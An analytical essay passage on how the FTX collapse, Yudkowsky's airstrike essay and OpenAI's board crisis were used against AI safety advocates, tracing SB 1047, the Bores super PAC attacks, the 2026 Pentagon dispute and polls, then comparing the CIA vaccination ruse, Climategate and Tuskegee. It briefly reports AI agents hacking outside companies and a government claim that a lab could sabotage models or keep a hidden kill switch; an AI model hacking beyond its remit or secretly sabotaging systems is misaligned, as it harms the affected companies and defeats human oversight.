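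Safety groups condemned the attack quickly and without qualification. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) appeared the same day and called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but told The Washington Post that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Mowshowitz urged activists to stop calling AI developers murderers and said PauseAI needed to take the consequences of its rhetoric more seriously.

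Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), again distinguishing state force from private violence. He argued that attacking one researcher or company could not work, because the others would carry on, and that only a global treaty restricting specialised AI chips could stop them all.

Some critics took this as an admission. Tan quoted an earlier answer in which Yudkowsky said his reason for not attacking data centres was that it would not make anyone safe, and concluded that his restraint was strategic, not moral. Yudkowsky had left some room for this reading in 2023, when he wrote that the distinction between lawful and unlawful force does not always match the distinction between right and wrong. Mowshowitz replied that advocates stress the futility of such attacks because nearly everyone already agrees they are immoral, so the futility is what needs explaining.

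Others argued that anyone who truly expected extinction would use violence, so advocates who condemned it must be cowards or frauds. This leaves advocates with no acceptable answer, since supporting violence would make them dangerous. It is a bad argument, because a person can believe the stakes are enormous and still think that murder is wrong and would not help. But it shifts the dispute from AI to whether advocates mean what they say, and more condemnations can't settle that. An exposed plan for a pivotal act would seem to prove these critics right.

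The attack's effect on advocates' standing is otherwise unclear. A member of Stop AI's leadership told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with it, and PauseAI had to answer for a stranger on a public forum while it was preparing a peaceful demonstration at the Capitol. This resembles the spillover from Volkswagen to other German carmakers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in the same article against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. Elmore expected the public to learn the difference as AI became a larger political issue, but no survey has tested whether it has.

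## Who used the episodes against AI safety advocates, and did it work?

Most of the people who used the three episodes against AI safety advocates were investors and AI executives, and the Trump administration later joined them. They used FTX most often, usually by naming Bankman-Fried as a donor. The heaviest attacks came when advocates seemed likely to slow a company down or get a law passed, sometimes years after the scandal. Americans still grew more worried about AI, and three large states passed AI safety laws. Nobody seems to have measured whether the attacks lowered trust in the advocates.

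### From FTX to the board crisis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, made one of the earliest attacks, and she had no investment to protect. She published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) a month after FTX went bankrupt. She noted that the press was scrutinising effective altruism over Bankman-Fried, then turned to a problem she considered neglected. She argued that the movement was steering AI research and had started a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. The FTX collapse gave her an occasion to write, but her argument didn't depend on it.

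The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made nearly the opposite complaint in June 2023, ten weeks after Yudkowsky's essay in TIME. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI. According to Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of his essay, he called the AI safety movement an apocalypse cult and offered the airstrike passage as evidence. He sorted its supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from restrictions. The names refer to two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. He also argued that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, not a living thing. Advocates reply that a system can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does.

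OpenAI's board crisis that November led more executives to criticize AI safety advocates. According to Roberts, Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) Armstrong's claim was conditional, and a later review found that the directors had not acted over safety, but most people had formed their opinions by then.

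Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering a future of free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. In the same op-ed, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he mocked Toner's job title at Georgetown University. The Information, which published the piece, disclosed that his firm had a stake in OpenAI.

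Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival AI company Cohere, wrote to his staff on the day Altman returned. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) quotes his view that people who believe they are "uniquely qualified to benefit, or even save, humanity" tend to accept extreme actions. Gomez had a commercial interest too, and in the same letter he criticised competitors' deals with cloud providers. But his charge is the most serious of the three, because it holds whatever the directors' reasons were and describes the thinking behind a pivotal act fairly well.

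FTX affected how people saw the crisis even when critics didn't mention it. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* introduced Toner and McCauley by saying that effective altruism's reputation had "cratered" the year before. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to AI safety groups, said the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary, EA-motivated governance was, and that the world should not rely on it.

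The winners had critics as well. Some of the winners called themselves effective accelerationists, meaning they wanted technology built as fast as possible. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismissed both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin philosophical cover for the industry's usual impulses. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that very rich people had stripped a non-profit of its power because they disliked its personnel decision.

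### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the argument moved from companies to legislation. SB 1047, a California bill co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe and made them liable for some of the harm their models caused. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed it, according to Fortune (2024).

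Some opponents attacked the bill's backers. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporting organisations with "EA just doing EA things." The newsletter From the New World, whose author belonged to a group that opposed the bill, described the Center for AI Safety as linked to the donors Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn. In a Reason magazine article excerpted in *The past and future of AI safety*, the same author listed Bankman-Fried first among the billionaires behind the movement. By then Bankman-Fried was in prison, and his foundation had been closed for nearly two years.

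Opponents also objected to the bill itself. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Others feared that the cost of compliance would cripple startups. Supporters replied that nearly all startups would be exempt because the bill covered only systems that cost more than $100 million or exceeded a set amount of computing power, as Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) explained.

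Liability was harder to settle. From the New World compared the bill to punishing a carmaker because a customer had mounted a machine gun on his car. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* predicted that advanced open-source AI would gradually die out, because a developer who publishes a model can't control what others do with it. The bill's defenders answered that a terrorist who adapts a model won't obey California's regulations, so the state has to regulate the developer. Both points are sound, and choosing between them depends on how dangerous one expects the models to become.

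Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that opponents published a poll with loaded wording, and that after people from both sides agreed on a neutral question, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

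The supporters didn't believe Newsom and suspected, without proof, that he was repaying wealthy technology donors. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reported that eight Democratic members of Congress from California had also asked for a veto. Neither Newsom's stated reason nor the suspected one involved FTX, so Bankman-Fried's name probably made little difference to the result.

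The fight over SB 1047 even won advocates some trust on the left. Socialist writers had suspected them of exaggerating AI's power on behalf of the companies that sell it, but this became harder to believe when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. The magazine Jacobin summed up the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity".

### Bankman-Fried returns as a donor

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who later blamed advocates for the attack on Altman's home. She had mapped hundreds of groups and attributed much of their money to a few donors, including Bankman-Fried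 and, by far the largest, Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy.

Bankman-Fried's share of this was small, since the FTX Future Fund's $32 million for AI safety is roughly 3% of a billion dollars. Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show what the donations did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires pay people to discuss. He added that rich people believing in a danger doesn't make it less real.

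The industry super PAC Leading the Future put Bankman-Fried into election advertising. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and this one started in August 2025 with $100 million. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, whom OpenAI's directors had removed as chairman in 2023. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores wrote that the group named him its main enemy in November and promised three weeks later to spend at least $10 million against him.

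An advertisement that December said Bores's bill would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and called him "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", according to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. In March 2026 an affiliated committee sent voters a mailer claiming "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling" him (TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*). The claim had some basis, as CoinDesk found over $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network in state election filings, in a report that MEXC republished. But Grigera Naón (2026) dates that network to 2022, before Bores wrote the RAISE Act.

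The attacks seem to have helped Bores. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* noted that he had not been close to leading the race when they began. Shortly before the primary, Piper (2026) reported in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that he had gained support since then. Money on his own side may explain some of that gain. A spokesman for Leading the Future told The Verge that Anthropic and its investors and executives had funded three super PACs for Bores, and called him "bought and sold" by them and the "Effective Altruist community" (The Verge Today (2026)).

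*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a forum post, claimed that the advertisements avoided AI safety because the industry's position was so unpopular. This is an exaggeration, since the December advertisement attacked Bores's bill directly. But that advertisement also brought up a convicted fraudster, evidently because its makers thought criticism of the bill was not enough on its own.

### The Pentagon dispute and "Americanism"

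In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose, and the company refused. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the company's business with the military and its contractors. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked effective altruism as "defective altruism" and accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

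None of this relied on the three episodes. In court, the government argued that Anthropic could sabotage its models or build in a "kill switch". The Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* reported that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of two designations and called the government's conduct "Orwellian". Still, the government's lawyers had raised the fear that a safety-minded company might secretly keep control of an AI on which others depend, although no such plan had been exposed.

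The larger campaign began in September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of several AI laboratories had called for slower development. On 14 September, Dario Amodei's remarks about pacing AI sent technology stocks down, and Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He called himself "the Hoax Buster", Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian".

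A week later a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser described Amodei as a builder of the effective altruist network and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". He mentioned Bankman-Fried but didn't connect him to any of the accusations. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for a slowdown, but Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei because his politics made him an easy target.

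The administration argued that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. An international slowdown would address much of this objection, but Trump rejected that too. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, saw the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it led to legislation, and noted that officials also feared for the stock market.

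Some later journalism connected people to FTX through long chains of association. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) investigated an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the government to slow automated AI research. One of the organisers, Page Hedley, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But Hedley held that post in 2024 and 2025, after the fund's team had resigned in November 2022.

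| When | Who | Interest | Episode used | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Andreessen | Invests in AI | Airstrike passage | AI safety is an apocalypse cult |
| November 2023 | Armstrong, Khosla, Gomez | An executive, an OpenAI investor and a rival | Board crisis | Believers wrecked a valuable company |
| 2024 | Opponents of SB 1047 | Mostly investors and AI companies | FTX, in passing | The bill would harm innovation |
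| November 2025 | Sacks | Trump adviser and venture capitalist | FTX | Billionaires paid for public fear |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Leading the Future and its affiliate | Funders include AI investors and OpenAI's president | FTX | A fraudster's network backs Bores |
| Early 2026 | Hegseth | In a contract dispute with Anthropic | None | Anthropic is defying the military |
| September 2026 | Trump's officials and allies | Growth, markets and rivalry with China | FTX, in one memo | Effective altruism is un-American |

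### Critics without a commercial stake

Several critics of the September campaign also criticized its target. Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, treated the administration's story as a conspiracy theory but thought effective altruism had worse faults than predicting doom. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026), in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, objected that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights.

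The most developed criticism came from Venkatesh Rao, a writer who has known people in the movement for nearly twenty years. In *EA Safety* (2026) he argued that its members reason very abstractly about morality and have a strong urge to act on their conclusions. He said they can distinguish 60% confidence from 80% but rarely doubt the framework that produced the number, including its assumptions about what has value and who is entitled to set priorities. Rao thought most of the movement's aims were good but still wanted others to check its growing power. His argument doesn't depend on a scandal, so advocates can't answer it by disowning Bankman-Fried.

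Others complained that advocates were too friendly with AI companies. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement had also become too willing to hand the future over to AI. His essay appeared in a magazine linked to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had published a similar attack there on utilitarians at AI companies. So part of the AI safety community now treats effective altruism as an obstacle.

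This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that advocates are trying to cripple the industry, unless one also accepts his charge that companies like Anthropic want rules that would hurt their competitors. Anthropic does fund political groups that favour regulation, so it is reasonable to ask about its motives, but a rule that benefits a company can also be necessary.

Advocates have mostly responded to the campaign by distancing themselves from particular labels, as the Amodeis had already done with effective altruism. Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told AFP that it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more of the movement's money for years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) called those who think AI will probably kill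 everyone a loud minority and said AI safety was increasingly a separate movement.

Olvera also admitted that, after many conversations, she had come to think a good number of the most vocal advocates privately see a smaller chance of extinction than they claim and "convey certainty to spur action". If she is right, critics have a reason to question advocates' honesty that has nothing to do with FTX.

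### What the polls of autumn 2026 can show

If the September campaign was meant to make Americans less afraid of AI, there is no sign that it worked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents supported independent safety standards by 86% to 9%, even if the standards slowed development. Asked about companies building powerful systems, 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A Politico poll that Forlini cited found 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

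In the similar spring 2023 poll, the figure was 46%. The questions differ, so the 27-point gap is only a rough guide to the size of the change, but the direction is clear. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported growing concern in a survey from 18–21 September, days after the Pentagon's post.

Forlini suggested that anti-AI feeling had grown since the campaign started. That may be true, but the growth can't be attributed to the campaign, because it began amid alarming news about AI agents and warnings from the people who build them. Concern might have risen even faster without the campaign.

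Republicans were the most likely to listen to Trump, so they are the natural group to compare with others. In the YouGov survey, 29% of them called AI's risks very serious, against 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. The campaign may have worked on its intended audience, or Republicans may have been less worried to begin with. To find out, researchers would need answers to the same question from before September, so they could compare the change among Republicans with the change among independents. Even that comparison would miss any effect on independents, who heard the same messages.

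The polls provide much less evidence about trust. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in them. Those leaders include Amodei, but also people who want to build faster. No pollster seems to have asked about effective altruism or AI safety organisations by name since the campaign began. The 2025 Pulse survey could serve as a baseline. So few people had heard of effective altruism then that the campaign may have introduced it to millions. Robinson told AFP that the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to conference attendance, but people who attend its conferences are the least likely to have believed Trump.

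### What happened to the laws

The SB 1047 veto was the opponents' clearest victory, but it didn't stop states from regulating large AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

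These laws mostly require companies to disclose and document what they do, so opponents avoided the broad liability that worried them in SB 1047. After the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball urged advocates to pursue transparency, whistleblower protection and audits separately, and predicted a sensible result. The states have now adopted all three. Advocates got less than they first asked for, but they probably would not have got this much without some credibility among lawmakers.

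The industry's allies also tried to get Congress to block state AI laws, but Congress had refused twice by December 2025, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025). Public concern probably explains the refusals better than affection for advocates does.

The administration's own position changed with events. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by May 2026 officials were discussing government review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access. The article, written by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. Mythos made part of the safety advocates'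 warning hard to dismiss but did not restore their reputation, and the same administration was attacking them again four months later.

That spring, an EA connection could still hurt a campaign for AI regulation. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists were among the founders of Humans First, the group behind the letter. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this led some of Trump's allies to suspect the group of being "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign for wealthy donors. The loyalists signed anyway, but conservatives who want AI regulation now face questions about who else supports it.

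### Why an old scandal comes back

Attacking someone costs money and attention, so opponents have little reason to do it until the target threatens something valuable. Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of stopping a law by two percentage points. It pays for itself only if the law would otherwise cost the industry more than:

$10 million ÷ 0.02 = $500 million

When FTX failed, there was no such law to stop. By 2025, AI companies were worth far more and states were writing rules for them. Defeating one candidate could also frighten others, and Bores's campaign said the super PAC's founders openly wanted to "make an example" of him.

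The later attacks followed threats to the industry more closely than they followed new disclosures, the rival explanation for their timing. Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his bill, and Trump's campaign began the day technology stocks fell. The conviction in November 2023 did make FTX more useful to opponents, since people can understand "convicted felon" without remembering the exchange. But the September attacks made little apparent use of the weeks of testimony about OpenAI's board that the *Musk v. Altman* trial had produced that spring. That testimony had partly vindicated the directors, and it took much longer to explain than a fraud conviction.

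A scandal can do new damage long after trust appears to have recovered. Effective altruists' satisfaction was almost back to its old level in 2024, a year before Bankman-Fried's name appeared in the campaign against Bores.

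## What happened in other fields when hidden plans were exposed?

Unlike the three AI episodes, the CIA's sham vaccination drive in Pakistan was a secret plan carried out for the public's supposed good. Researchers could measure the reaction to its exposure by counting children who missed their vaccines. After The Guardian exposed the drive in 2011, vaccination fell sharply in districts that sympathised with the Taliban, then began to recover about a year later.

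Two other exposures help explain why some damage to trust fades and some lasts. In 2009 someone published climate scientists' stolen emails, which reduced trust in the scientists although inquiries later cleared them of dishonesty. In 1972 a reporter revealed that American health officials had run a study that left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and people still cite it to explain why many Black Americans distrust doctors.

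### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending soldiers into an allied country, so it planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden that May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

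The Pakistani Taliban had long preached that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, especially girls. The ruse did not support that story, but it proved that a vaccinator could be working for the CIA, which made the Taliban's other claims easier to believe. The group stepped up its campaign against vaccination in sermons, newspapers and illegal radio shows. A religious edict in June 2012 named Afridi as evidence that polio workers might be spies.

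*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) studied how parents reacted, using a household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 in 115 districts. The paper counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card, because parents often misremember. Its vaccination rates are therefore lower than the true ones.

The researchers first compared children by date of birth. Most Pakistani parents who vaccinate against polio do so in a child's first three months. Parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore mostly decided before the ruse became public, while children born after July 2011 reached vaccination age afterward. The main comparison left out children born in between. Measles vaccination starts at about nine months, so for that vaccine the researchers left out a full year of births.

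They then compared districts by how well a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban had done in the 2008 election. Parents in its strongholds had probably heard more of the propaganda and been readier to believe it. Putting the two comparisons together gives a difference-in-differences estimate:

vaccinated = β × (born after July 2011) × (Islamist support) + birth-month effect + district effect + other controls

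"Vaccinated" is 1 if a child was vaccinated and 0 if not, and Islamist support is measured in standard deviations. The birth-month effect removes anything that changed for all Pakistani children at once, and the district effect removes lasting differences between districts, such as wealth or piety. The main estimate, β, is the extra change in vaccination after the exposure for each standard deviation of Islamist support.

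| First dose | Average share vaccinated | Extra fall per standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | 45% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 28% | 5.4 points | 19% |
| All three | 25% | 5.7 points | 23% |

The difference was much larger between districts near the top of the range of Islamist support (the 90th percentile) and those near the bottom (the 10th), a relative fall of 23% to 39%. The fall was greater for girls than for boys. For polio, it was 7.3 points for girls and 4.5 for boys, as one would expect if some parents believed the rumour about sterilisation.

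These figures show where trust fell most, but not how much it fell in Pakistan as a whole, because the birth-month effect would absorb any drop that was the same size in every district. In the districts with the least Islamist support, though, vaccination rates at each age looked similar before and after the exposure, so most of the damage seems to have happened where people already had a reason to listen to the Taliban.

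### Could something else have caused the fall?

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no downward trend in vaccination in Islamist districts among children born before the exposure. They also adjusted for mothers' education, access to health care, armed conflict and local prosperity, as measured by satellite images of lights at night. Adjusting for mothers' education changed the polio estimate the most, reducing it from 5.8 points to 4.4.

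Parents were probably refusing vaccines that were still on offer, rather than going without because vaccinators had stopped coming. Militants began killing health workers in July 2012 and had killed about 70 by the time of the study, but nearly all the children in the main comparison were born before the killings began. The sample also left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where many of the attacks took place. Government records show that the number of polio drives changed no differently in Islamist districts than elsewhere, and accounting for those drives barely changed the results.

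Parents' distrust also spread from vaccinators to other medical care. For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, parents with a sick child were about 6 percentage points less likely to consult a doctor, hospital or government health worker, and mothers were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to give birth with a traditional attendant.

Support for Islamist parties predicted the fall in vaccination much better than the number of clashes involving the Taliban did, which suggests that parents had changed their minds about vaccines and were not simply afraid of the Taliban.

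The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the propaganda. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources. If the news alone had put parents off, it should have fallen most where people followed Pakistan's mainstream media, which covered the ruse widely. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from a 2013 survey, and by then the exposure could already have changed where people got their news. Still, it suggests that much of the ruse's damage came from the Taliban being able to use a true story in their propaganda.

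### How long the damage lasted

The loss was clearest among children born in the first year after the exposure. The gap between districts narrowed for those born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators had begun to work with local religious leaders and carried books and videos of religious rulings that vaccines were safe and permissible. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this may explain the recovery, but they did not test it.

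A promise from the CIA can't have started the recovery. The deans of twelve leading American schools of public health protested to President Obama in January 2013, and the White House announced only later that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes as cover. Pakistan had sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison in 2012. The accusation against the CIA was true, so nobody could clear the agency. Ordinary vaccinators were difficult to clear because Afridi's own staff had not known whom they were working for.

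A year of distrust can do harm for much longer. Pakistani parents who had not vaccinated a child in the first few months rarely did so later, so the children who missed out in 2011 and 2012 mostly stayed unprotected. After the exposure, each standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, when the average was 0.9. This estimate is rougher than the vaccination figures because the data cover only four years, including 2014, and by then attacks and local bans had also disrupted vaccination drives.

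The tribal areas probably fared worse than the districts in the study. In survey data cited in *Eradicating polio in Pakistan*, only 25% of residents there trusted vaccinators, compared with 61% in places with little conflict. Militants were still killing vaccination workers between 2016 and 2019, according to *Vaccine confidence* (2020). The Taliban had opposed polio drives before the ruse, so the ruse can't be the only cause of these attacks, but it gave them an excuse that was hard to refute. The CIA's plan mostly harmed children and health workers who had no part in it.

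### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia and posted more than a thousand emails and documents from its Climatic Research Unit. Opponents of climate policy called the affair "Climategate". They quoted a few of the emails as proof that scientists had exaggerated global warming, suppressed research they disagreed with and conspired to delete messages that the public had a right to request. In the best-known email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was referring to some tree-ring records, and he and his colleagues said critics had taken the phrase out of context.

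*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares a survey of 2,164 American adults in late 2008 with a survey of another 1,001 around New Year 2010, a few weeks after the story broke. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points to 74%. Respondents still trusted scientists far more than television weather reporters (56%) or the mainstream media (36%).

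Only about a quarter of Americans had both heard of the emails and followed the story at all. Of these, 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said they now trusted scientists more. Taken at face value, this means that the emails lowered trust among:

0.25 × 0.53 = 13% of American adults

The true figure may be smaller, because the question had the same weakness as the charity polls after the Oxfam scandal. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the loss was mainly among political conservatives and strongly individualistic people, many of whom opposed climate policy anyway. They heard about the scandal from people they already agreed with, as the parents in Islamist districts did.

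Concern about climate change fell along with trust, while concern about AI kept rising after all three scandals. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening dropped from 71% to 57%, and the share who were somewhat or very worried dropped from 63% to 50%. The emails can't explain all of the decline, since most people had not followed the story. A recession, less news coverage of the climate, a change of government and an unusual winter also came between the two surveys.

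Jon Krosnick, a pollster at Stanford, gave more weight to the weather. According to Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact*, he thought some people had seen cooler temperatures and concluded that warming might have stopped. He also thought scientists were overreacting to the emails. He admitted that regard for climate scientists could in theory have dropped since his 2009 survey, but thirty years' experience led him to call this very unlikely. Leiserowitz and colleagues, however, had measured a drop.

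The inquiries mostly favoured the scientists, and the only crime proven in the affair was the hacking. Jones had stepped down during an independent investigation. In July 2010 it found no reason to doubt the researchers' honesty, but criticised them for not being open enough. Pennsylvania State University cleared Michael Mann, the American scientist most involved, of all four charges against him. By then both men had received death threats, Jones said he had thought of suicide, and Senator James Inhofe had called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

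It is hard to say whether clearing the scientists restored trust in them. The survey came half a year before the main findings, and the public may have lost interest before they came out. Researchers Anderegg and Goldsmith studied Google searches and found that people quickly forgot the emails, according to The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?*. By September 2012, the share of Americans who believed that global warming was happening had returned to 70%. That figure measures belief, not trust, and the economy and the weather had changed again, but it makes lasting damage to the scientists' case unlikely.

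### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed 600 poor Black men in Macon County, Alabama, 399 of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed without treatment (Tulane University's *Health justice remains elusive 50 years after Tuskegee Syphilis Study*). Doctors told the men they had "bad blood", let them believe they were getting treatment, and offered them hot meals and burial payments. Penicillin was the standard cure by the mid-1940s, but the doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from seeking care elsewhere. When Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, most of the men were dead, many from causes related to syphilis. Dozens of wives and children had caught the disease.

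The best-known attempt to measure the effect on other Black Americans is Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*. They expected the news to affect people more the more they resembled the victims, so they compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men and with Black women, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee. In simplified form, the comparison with white men is:

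effect = (change for Black men − change for white men, near Tuskegee) − (the same difference, far from Tuskegee)

For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee they lived, older Black men had 1.3 fewer contacts with a doctor each year relative to white men and about one fewer relative to Black women, a fall of 20–30%. Men with less education and income, who were most like the victims, reacted most. Deaths among older Black men rose by about 4% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the exposure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the 3.9-year gap between Black and white men in 1980.

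Worse access to health care is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Black Americans' access was improving at the time. The researchers found no similar pattern when they compared white men with white women. When they repeated the calculation for distance from other places in the United States, between 92% and 98% of those places gave a weaker result than Tuskegee. In a 1998 survey, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were also more distrustful of doctors, even though President Clinton had apologised for the study the year before. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether the apology reduced the mistrust.

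The method is weak because it relies on distance from Tuskegee. News of the study spread across the country, and a Black man in Chicago may have been as horrified as one in Alabama, in which case the method would underestimate the reaction. It would overestimate the reaction if something else was harming Black men near Tuskegee after 1972. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), Robert Kaestner reexamined the data and concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. He found it plausible that the study had created mistrust but saw no credible evidence that it had raised Black men's death rate, so the estimate of 1.4 years is in serious dispute.

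Mistrust doesn't always change what people do. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, described a survey that tested the common belief that Tuskegee had made Black Americans less willing to take part in medical research. Black respondents were more afraid than white respondents of becoming guinea pigs, but they were just as willing to participate.

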